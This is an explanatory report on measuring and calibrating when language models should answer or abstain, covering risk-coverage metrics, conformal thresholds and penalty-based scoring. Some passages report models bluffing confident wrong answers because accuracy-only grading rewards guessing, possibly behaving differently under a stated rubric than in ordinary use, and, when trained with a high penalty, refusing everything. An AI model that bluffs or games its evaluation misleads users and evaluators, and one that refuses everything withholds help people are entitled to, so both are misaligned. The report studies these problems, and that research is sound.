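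Excess AURC does not solve this problem, though it was meant to. On a large test, random scores give an excess AURC of −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.347 when the error rate r is 50 percent and 0.095 when it is 10 percent. The 90-percent model with random scores therefore has the same excess AURC as the imaginary model, whose AUROC is 0.84. The prediction rejection ratio does better here because it is 0 for random scores at any accuracy.

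The second problem is how heavily the most confident answers weigh. A wrong answer at position t in the ranking raises the selective risk at that point and at every later one, so it adds

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

to the area. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place adds 0.010. Answer 3, the imaginary model's confident error, adds 0.143, which is more than half of its AURC.

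Zhou and colleagues derive the same weights for a large test. AURC is then an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. The weights average 1 and grow without limit as G approaches 1. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one with higher confidence than 99 percent of the answers has a weight of 4.6.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compares two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better ranking but a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, four very confident ones produced peaks that raised the first quarter of its curve. The most confident errors of both methods turned out to be on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

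Wrong labels are a serious concern when testing language models, because graders often reject acceptable answers. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) examined 100 trivia answers that their system had given confidently but that were marked wrong. They found that 62 percent were valid but worded differently from the reference answer, or included slightly more or less text. In a similar sample from another dataset, the figure was 34 percent. These grading mistakes affect confident answers, where AURC gives errors the most weight.

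### Two models in opposite orders

AURC and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders even when the models are equally accurate. This can happen when model A makes one very confident error but otherwise ranks its answers perfectly, while model B's three most confident answers are right and the rest of its ranking mixes right and wrong answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, most confident first | 1 wrong, 5 right, 4 wrong | 3 right, 4 wrong, 2 right, 1 wrong |
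| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.406 | 0.317 |

Model A has a better AUROC than Model B because it misorders only 5 of its 25 pairs of right and wrong answers, while Model B misorders 8. But its AURC is worse, because the one wrong answer it ranks too high is the answer it is most confident in.

Which model is better depends on how many answers the user needs. At 60 percent coverage, Model A gets one of six answers wrong and Model B gets three wrong. At 30 percent coverage, Model A gets one of three wrong and Model B gets none wrong. A user who can tolerate at most 10 percent errors can use Model B for three questions but can't use Model A at all, because its selective risk never falls below one in six. So there is some basis for the AURC ranking.

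AURC can favor a model that is worse on both accuracy and AUROC. Suppose Model B's eighth answer had been wrong. Its accuracy would fall to 40 percent and its AUROC would become 0.79, both below Model A's, but its AURC would be 0.350, still better than Model A's 0.406. Traub and colleagues consider this disqualifying because they require a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays fixed.

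AUROC is also misleading here. Model B's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.79 when one of its right answers became wrong, because the model had ranked that answer low. AUROC doesn't measure accuracy, so it can rise when a model gets more of its low-confidence answers wrong.

### The generalized risk-coverage curve

Traub and colleagues propose changing the denominator of selective risk. Their generalized risk divides the wrong answers by the number of all questions, not just those answered:

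generalized risk = E / N = selective risk × coverage

As coverage grows over the ten answers, the share of all questions on which a user would receive a wrong answer is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5. This share never falls, because a right answer leaves it unchanged and a wrong one raises it. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the average of that share over all coverages. A lower AUGRC is better, and the worst possible value is 0.5.

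AUGRC has an exact relation to accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For the ten answers, the AUGRC is 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.165, which is the area under straight lines that join the points, starting from zero. A plain average of the ten values gives 0.19, but the difference disappears on large tests. The second term, 0.125, is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and the first, 0.04, is the amount added by misordered pairs. If two questions are drawn at random, twice the AUGRC is the chance that the model got both wrong, or that it got one wrong and was more confident in that one.

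Improving accuracy or AUROC always lowers AUGRC. Model A scores 0.175, Model B 0.205, and the altered Model B 0.230. Under AUGRC, an error's weight falls linearly from the most confident answer to the least, so a single confident mistake cannot dominate the score.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence methods on six image datasets, using both AURC and AUGRC. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the datasets. Both rankings were stable when they resampled the test data, so chance does not explain the difference. The experiment included no text data, and it does not show which measure a user should prefer.

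AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when two confidence scores rank the same set of answers, because accuracy is then fixed and AUGRC is just AUROC on another scale. Many language-model studies make this comparison. Computing the prediction rejection ratio from the generalized curve also gives a rescaled AUROC, 2 × AUROC − 1. For the ten answers, that is 0.68 instead of 0.71, so papers that report the ratio should state which curve they used.

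When models differ in accuracy, AUGRC can give that difference too much weight. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but has random confidence scores gets a slightly better AUGRC (0.050) than a model that is right 68 percent of the time and ranks every correct answer above every wrong one (0.051). But the second model can answer 68 percent of questions without error, while the first is wrong on one answer in ten at any threshold. The second model has the better AURC, 0.058 against 0.100, which matches what a cautious user would want.

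Generalized risk also does not measure how often released answers are wrong, which is what a person reading an answer wants to know. Declining more questions lowers generalized risk even if the released answers get no better. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for measuring errors among released answers. They object only to averaging it over thresholds, and they suggest using the area under only part of the curve for applications in which some coverages are irrelevant. The curve itself, reported with the accuracy at full coverage, is therefore more informative than any of the areas.

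### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

An evaluator draws the curve knowing which answers are correct, but a working system needs its threshold before the questions arrive. The standard procedure is to choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled questions, then keep it fixed while measuring selective risk on new questions. Researchers call the labelled set the calibration set, though the scores need not be calibrated in the usual sense.

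Phillips and colleagues used the simplest rule, which takes the loosest threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is within the target. They then measured the target calibration error, the average gap between the target and the error rate on test questions, for targets from 5 to 30 percent. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds based on entropy scores gave error rates well above the strict targets.

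The ten answers show why the simple rule is risky. With a target of 20 percent, the rule picks the dip at five answers, one of which is wrong. The rule selects points on the curve where the measured error rate is low, and some of those are low by luck. Five answers are also very little evidence. A model with a true error rate of 66 percent would still make at most one error in five answers about one time in twenty.

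*COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) therefore replaces the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound. For each threshold, it counts the released calibration answers, m, and the wrong ones among them, w. The bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934), is the highest true error rate at which w or fewer errors would still occur with probability δ, a small number such as 0.05. At δ = 0.05, 10 errors in 100 answers give a bound of about 16 percent, and 100 errors in 1,000 give about 12 percent.

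They start from a strict threshold and loosen it until the bound first exceeds the target, then keep the last threshold that passed. If they instead tried hundreds of thresholds in any order and kept the loosest one that passed, a bad threshold would have hundreds of chances to pass by luck. With a fixed order, the scan can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ. In practice the scan has to begin at a threshold that already releases a reasonable number of answers, since even 13 right answers out of 13 leave the bound above 20 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also combines an upper confidence bound with the loosest threshold that meets the target.

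If the calibration questions and the future questions are independent draws from the same source, the guarantee is that the true selective risk at the deployed threshold is within the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The remaining δ allows for an unrepresentative calibration set, which the developer could not detect from the data.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods base their guarantees on exchangeability instead of confidence bounds. The calibration questions and the new question must be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one source meet this condition.

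Suppose a developer wants to release wrong answers to at most 20 percent of all questions, and uses the ten answers as the calibration set. When an eleventh question arrives, symmetry makes any of the eleven equally likely to be the new one. If a threshold releases at most two wrong answers among the eleven, the chance that it releases a wrong answer to the new question is therefore at most 2/11, or about 18 percent. The developer cannot know yet whether the new answer is wrong, so they assume it is and allow only one released error among the ten. The loosest threshold that does this is just above 0.60 and releases the first five answers. The bound still holds if the new answer is actually right, because the assumption can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never releases more wrong answers.

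This bounds generalized risk, which is the share of all questions, including those the system declines, that get a wrong answer. According to Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, the work that coined the term "conformal abstention" bounded this kind of risk. Such a bound can be a weak guarantee, because a system that answers one question in five and gets half of those wrong still gives wrong answers to only 10 percent of all questions.

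Selective risk is harder to bound because the last step of the argument fails. A stricter threshold can raise selective risk, as it does in the ten-answer example, where releasing three answers instead of five raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.333. For a target risk of 20 percent, an earlier conformal method gave each released wrong answer 0.8 points and each released right answer −0.2 points, then chose the loosest threshold with a calibration total of −1 or less. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, built an artificial population in which this rule has a selective risk of 20.8 percent with 25 calibration questions. They calculated the figure exactly, so the method's guarantee is false as stated.

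Their repair begins with a threshold, the anchor, that a separate labelled sample shows to be safe with some margin. The search may then go past the anchor by only a limited number of calibration answers. The limit comes from assuming that every extra answer is wrong and checking that the margin can pay for it. The resulting guarantee is about this ratio:

(average number of wrong answers released) / (average number of answers released) ≤ target

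Both averages are taken over new questions and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The threshold from one calibration set may therefore do worse, as long as thresholds from other sets do well enough to offset it. Because the anchor's margin is an estimate, the whole statement holds with a stated confidence level, which was 95 percent in the experiments.

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the method with four Qwen models over 100 random splits of the data. Some of their results at a target of 20 percent are below. The second column of each pair gives the error among released answers.

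| Questions and model | Coverage, earlier rule | Error | Coverage, repaired rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 9.1% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

The repaired rule has a valid guarantee, but it made far fewer errors than it was allowed and, with the smallest model on TriviaQA, answered almost nothing. The earlier rule lacks that guarantee, yet it never exceeded the target by more than about a quarter of a percentage point in these experiments. The repaired rule answered so little on TriviaQA because its safety margin depends on the number of answers the anchor releases multiplied by how far their error rate is below the target, and this product was small there. Poor ranking was not the cause,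 since AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85 on both sets of questions. Variants of Learn then Test, an older approach that bounds the risk of the deployed threshold with high probability, released more answers than the repaired rule in 51 of 60 comparisons.

False-discovery control uses another kind of average, treating every released answer as a discovery and every released wrong answer as a false discovery. Conformal alignment, a 2024 method by Gui, Jin and Ren, works on a batch of new questions. In its simplest form, it counts the wrong calibration answers with confidence scores at least as high as a given new answer's, adds 1, and divides by the size of the calibration set plus 1. If two of 99 calibration answers are wrong and score at least as high, the result is 3/100. This is a p-value, and a low one means that wrong answers seldom score so high.

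The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sets the cut-off. It sorts the p-values of the M new answers from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most target × k/M, and releases the k answers with the lowest p-values. With 50 new answers and a target of 10 percent, it releases 20 if the twentieth p-value is at most 0.04 and no later p-value meets its own threshold. On average over batches, the share of wrong answers among those released is within the target.

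A batch with no released answers counts as zero in this average. A system that released nothing in nine batches out of ten, and only wrong answers in the tenth, would have a false discovery rate of 10 percent. Wang, Duan and colleagues use "false discovery rate" for the selective risk at a fixed threshold, which empty batches do not lower. In their experiments, *COIN* kept more correct answers than conformal alignment at the same targets.

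None of these guarantees applies to an individual answer. A system that meets a 10 percent target may be wrong every time it answers a question about a particular disease, if such questions are rare enough. The guarantees also cover only what the grader counts as an error. They no longer hold when new questions stop resembling the calibration questions or when a developer updates the model, because the scores then no longer relate to error rates as they did on the calibration set.

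### When the questions change

Kamath and colleagues studied selective answering in 2020 with BERT, an early language model they had trained on a question set called SQuAD to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Each test mixed SQuAD questions evenly with questions from one of five other sets. The model got about 81 percent right on SQuAD and between 18 and 48 percent on the other sets, so refusing every question from those sets would have lost many right answers.

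The model's confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, but less than its accuracy did. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD questions and 45 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore accepted too many answers to unfamiliar questions and rejected too many answers to familiar ones. Ranking answers by the model's own probability gave 48 percent coverage at 80 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for a perfect ranking.

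Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second classifier to predict whether the model was right, using the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data included questions from a dataset other than SQuAD and the source of the unfamiliar test questions. Coverage at 80 percent accuracy rose to 56 percent. Training the classifier on SQuAD data alone achieved most of that gain, raising coverage to 54 percent. The classifier's advantage nearly vanished when all the test questions came from a single source, which fits the diagnosis that mixing sources was the problem. These coverages come from the test curve itself, so they show what the best threshold could have achieved, and a threshold chosen in advance might do worse.

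Lee and colleagues drop the assumption that questions come from a fixed source. Their system keeps adjusting its threshold as users give a thumbs up or down to the answers they see. Each reaction also applies to any looser threshold, which would have released the same answer. The guarantee then covers the whole history of questions, in any order, and allows an excess over the target that shrinks as the history grows.

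In the experiments, GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B answered 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a target of 10 percent. The mix stayed constant during each run.

| Share of Natural Questions | Selective risk, GPT-5.4 | Selective risk, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The system gave more wrong answers than its target allowed when most of the questions were hard. This is consistent with the theorem, which at 60,000 questions still allows an excess of about five wrong answers per hundred questions, but that is a weak guarantee when the target is 10 percent. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave the thumbs up and down. It agreed with human graders on about 92 percent of a sample, so the grading error was also nearly as large as the target.

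The error rate on each dataset hardly depended on the mix of questions. It stayed at about 5 to 7 percent on TriviaQA and 16 to 21 percent on Natural Questions. Even in the runs that met the overall target, someone who asked only questions from Natural Questions, the harder dataset, would have received wrong answers at nearly twice the target rate.

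## Scoring rules that give credit for not answering

A risk-coverage curve shows which combinations of coverage and selective risk a system can reach, but not which one a user should choose. That choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a scoring rule specifies by assigning points to each outcome. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so abstaining never scores better than guessing.

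### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The proof takes two lines:

1. An abstention scores 0, and an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average.
2. If one of finitely many possible answers is right, the likeliest has p above 0, so giving it beats abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues' Observation 1 is that a model graded only on accuracy scores better on average by guessing than by not answering, whatever it believes and however uncertain it is. For example, a model that picks random birthdays for 3,650 people it knows nothing about will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, so its accuracy will be higher than if it had said "I don't know" every time. Guessing also improves the expected score of a model with a search engine whenever the search finds nothing.

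### The break-even rule

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. L is the error penalty. An answer with probability p of being right scores on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

Call the right-hand side t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. In the other direction, L = t/(1 − t). This is Chow's rule from 1970 in different units. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. That is a misprint for 3, since a penalty of 2 breaks even at two thirds.)

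The imaginary model with ten answers, five of them right, would score as follows if it answered only when its confidence exceeded the threshold.

| Error penalty | Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Score per question | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −4 |

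At a penalty of 3, the model follows the rule and still scores no better than if it had never answered. Three of its four answers are right, which is the break-even rate, although its average confidence was 0.875. Giving only its two most confident answers would have scored 0.2. The rule fails here because it depends on accurate probabilities and the imaginary model is overconfident.

The score also depends directly on the two quantities that make up the risk-coverage curve:

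score = coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × selective risk)

A system therefore scores above zero only if the share of right answers among those it gives is higher than t.

A test can give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, with 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), the last of which is −L. So a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and a credit of 0.75 for abstaining create the same incentive and rank systems in the same order. In the example, following the rule earns 0.75 on the credit scale, the same as never answering, and answering everything earns 0.5.

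The choice of scale matters when comparing or averaging scores across thresholds. At t = 0.9, a perfect model beats one that never answers by 1 point on the penalty scale but by 0.1 on the credit scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the same difference between two methods at that threshold as 0.063 on the penalty scale and 0.006 on the credit scale.

### The case for stating the rule

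Error penalties are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They also propose applying it to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many accuracy tests reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appeared on four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which test knowledge and reasoning; Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH; IFEval, which tests instruction-following; SWE-bench, which tests software repair; and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a grading model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply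 containing a hallucination may get 5 or 6.

The sample is small and covers only headline scores. HELM, a large collection of tests whose main leaderboard is one of the four, also includes a bias test in which "can't be determined" is often the right answer. The survey still supports the claim that the most visible scores gave developers no reason to make models abstain, but it can't show how much developers respond to those scores. GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of SimpleQA questions, so OpenAI evidently released a model that abstains often despite the incentive.

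Stating the penalty for wrong answers spares developers from having to agree on what it should be. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often wins when the penalty is low, a model that often abstains wins when it is high, and the model has no information about which kind of test it is taking. A single model can be best at every penalty level if the penalty is stated, because it can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high.

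When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that abstaining would earn nothing, it left only 1.5 percent of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent. The accuracy of o4-mini hardly changed, at 20.2 percent. The ordinary test had ranked o4-mini first because GPT-5-mini had abstained on some questions it would have answered correctly.

### The experiment with four frontier models

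The earlier test of four frontier models at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 was part of a larger experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, which they call a mitigation, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

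In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the others, it also stated a credit for abstaining of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At zero credit the instructions forbade abstaining, so the mitigation instead picked the better of the two answers. The baseline was the average score of the same two answers, and using the same answers removes much of the random variation from the comparison.

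Each cell below gives the score without and then with the mitigation.

| Model | Question alone, accuracy | Question alone, penalty 1 | Stated penalty 0 | Stated penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
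| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The mitigation lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers (the gap between the first two columns), from about 28 to 9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 30 to 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. With the rule stated, the mitigation raised every model's score at all four penalties. Without the mitigation, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 percent at a penalty of 9.

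The second column complicates the case for disclosing the penalty, because the mitigation improved all four scores even when the evaluators subtracted a point for each error without telling the models. The penalty alone is therefore enough to make this mitigation worth adopting. Disclosing the penalty has the separate benefit of raising baseline scores, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. At penalty 0, the mitigation's gain comes from choosing between two answers instead of from abstaining, so it is weak evidence about hallucination.

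### Objections and replies

Chatbot users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt states a scoring rule and keep bluffing otherwise, and an open-rubric test would miss this. The models do behave differently in the two settings. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37 percent of the questions right when given only the question and 46 percent when told to guess. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They suggest that such tests, with penalties suited to each question, could measure whether a model recognises when an error would be serious. They defend stating the rule on the grounds that people also guess more in exams than in everyday life, and a model can learn the same distinction only if it can tell when it is in an exam. That is a good reason to add open rubrics, but measuring a chatbot's default behaviour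 still requires tests without them.

A single penalty also treats all errors as equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a lift's capacity limit does more harm than inventing the expansion of an acronym. They agree that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. They instead propose testing at several penalties, which can be arbitrary or even random as long as the model knows them. This makes the grading fair to the model, but the average score doesn't measure real-world harm, so the score at the penalty closest to a buyer's own situation is more useful to them.

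Many useful replies are neither answers nor abstentions. A model might say "probably 1912", leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as better than a division into right and wrong alone. They would like later tests to handle hedged language, though they note that explicit probabilities can sound absurd, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

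The third category is hard to apply even to short answers. Moon had a grading model classify replies from small open models and found that 12.7 percent declared an abstention in the first sentence and another 7.7 percent abstained without such a declaration. For one reasoning model, the grading model counted 20 percent of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for a declaration counted 1 percent. Such disagreements affect scores more when wrong answers are penalized, because a vague reply can score −9 if graded as a wrong answer and 0 if graded as an abstention.

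An open-rubric score may reward following instructions as well as self-knowledge. To do well, a model has to notice that it is allowed to abstain, estimate its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Kalai and colleagues regard this mixture as intended, because a good student knows the subject and also knows when guessing is appropriate. They propose comparing results across penalties to see whether a model adjusts. But Moon's experiments show that comparing abstention rates alone is not enough.

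### What models do with a stated threshold

Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues to test 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to reply only with the answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
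|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line affects abstention far more than the threshold, which has almost no effect. Without the line, abstention even fell as the threshold rose, when it should have increased. An evaluator who saw only the 91 percent might conclude that these models were responding to the penalty.

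Comparing a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds is a stricter check. If the model's estimate of its chance of being right doesn't change with the threshold, it can't reasonably decline a question at 0.5 and answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, the models made decisions inconsistent with any fixed estimate on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and one did so on 40 percent. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might change the model's confidence.

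Moon also tried to separate applying the threshold from estimating the probability. Moon showed the model its own answer, gave it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer under the rule. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, so they could apply the rule to some extent when given the probability. But when they had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

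Larger models don't all behave this way. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to penalties. They gave 11 frontier models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions while getting more than 10 percent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right on 90 percent and wrong on 10 percent scores −9.1 per question. The two studies used different models, subjects and wording, so it is unclear why their results differ. Models may find it easier to recognise that they don't know an answer when the question is about an obscure fact.

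### I-CALM: payoffs, confidence and norms in a prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention using only a prompt. They ask the model to state its confidence, tell it the points for each outcome, and give it five general principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. The points are usually 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.

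The test has two stages. The model first answers or abstains. If it abstains, the evaluator then asks for its best guess, which reveals whether the withheld answer would have been right. This allows a direct measure of how well the model chose:

J = share of wrong answers withheld + share of right answers given − 1

Abstaining at random scores 0 and perfect selection scores 1. Zong and colleagues compared their prompt with a simple filter that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and releases as many answers as the prompt does. These are the results on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects.

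| Model | Coverage | Selective risk, filter | Selective risk, I-CALM | J, filter | J, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The prompt clearly improves on asking the question plainly. At a penalty of 1, it raises GPT-5 mini's score from −0.06 to 0.16. Its advantage over the filter is less certain. Zong and colleagues report an average gain in J of 28.7 percent, but the individual results are a loss of 8 percent for GPT-5 mini and gains of 16 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Llama.

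For GPT-5 mini, removing any of three parts of the prompt lowered J. Without the payoffs, J fell to 0.33 and coverage rose from 56 to 76 percent. Without the request for confidence, J fell to 0.30 and coverage to 25 percent, so the model was withholding many good answers. Without the principles, J fell to 0.38, even though the principles contain no information about the questions or the scoring. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt had a higher J than the versions that lacked the principles or the credit for abstaining.

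The models were not calculating a break-even point, however. With a penalty L for a wrong answer and a credit a for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score when the probability p of being right exceeds (L + a)/(1 + L). Raising the penalty from its usual 1 to 100 moves this threshold from 0.7 to 0.994, so GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was almost certain. With the prompt that omitted the principles, its selective risk was 41.8 percent before the change and 42.5 percent after. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 did lower selective risk, to 28.5 percent. But abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should never have answered, and it still gave two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

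Zong and colleagues conclude that the credit for abstaining matters far more than the penalty. Moon's thresholds are themselves credits for abstaining, yet Moon found that changing their size had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if models respond to whether a prompt rewards abstention but respond much less to the size of the reward. If that is right, a prompt can make a model more cautious but can't reliably set its threshold.

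### Training on a stated penalty

A developer can use the scoring rule itself as the reward in reinforcement learning, stating a different threshold with each training question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, drawing thresholds evenly between 0 and 1. The model learned to abstain, but at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold. It lost accuracy because it abstained even at a threshold of 0, where it should always have answered.

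Terven and colleagues point out that the threshold can have no effect on training. They gave 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is the penalty scale multiplied by 1 − t. Their training method samples several replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. If all the replies are answers, a right one earns 1 point more than a wrong one whatever the value of t, so changing t doesn't affect the comparison. The model can learn to respond to the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions, and a model that seldom abstains produces few of those.

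Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points for a model rewarded according to the stated threshold and by 2.2 points for a control model whose reward always used 0.75.

Mohamadi and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for each penalty. They obtained the rates below using Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of the MATH benchmark, and the scores can be calculated from these rates.

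| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

For each penalty in the last two columns, the model trained with that penalty does best. The most striking result came from training with a penalty of 1, which nearly halved the errors and lost only one percentage point of right answers. But a very high penalty can produce a model that refuses everything, as happened with a smaller model on logic puzzles at a penalty of 20. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. Its behavior changed in the right direction, but only weakly, and it did not match the separate models.

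Moon fine-tuned one open model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer only when a separate estimate of its chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. After training at four thresholds, the model answered 64, 27 and 5 percent of questions at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, so it answered less often as the threshold rose, as intended. But this learning was fragile. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model went back to answering 93 percent of questions.

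### Rewarding honest confidence instead

Wu and colleagues found a way round the stated threshold. The model gives an answer along with a confidence q, and the evaluator applies the threshold afterwards. Since the user's threshold is unknown during training, the reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They use a scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The average is then

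reward = 2q − q² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

The reward is 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the model's stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The Brier score is the average of this squared difference. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 0.6 and 0.32 by stating 0.8.

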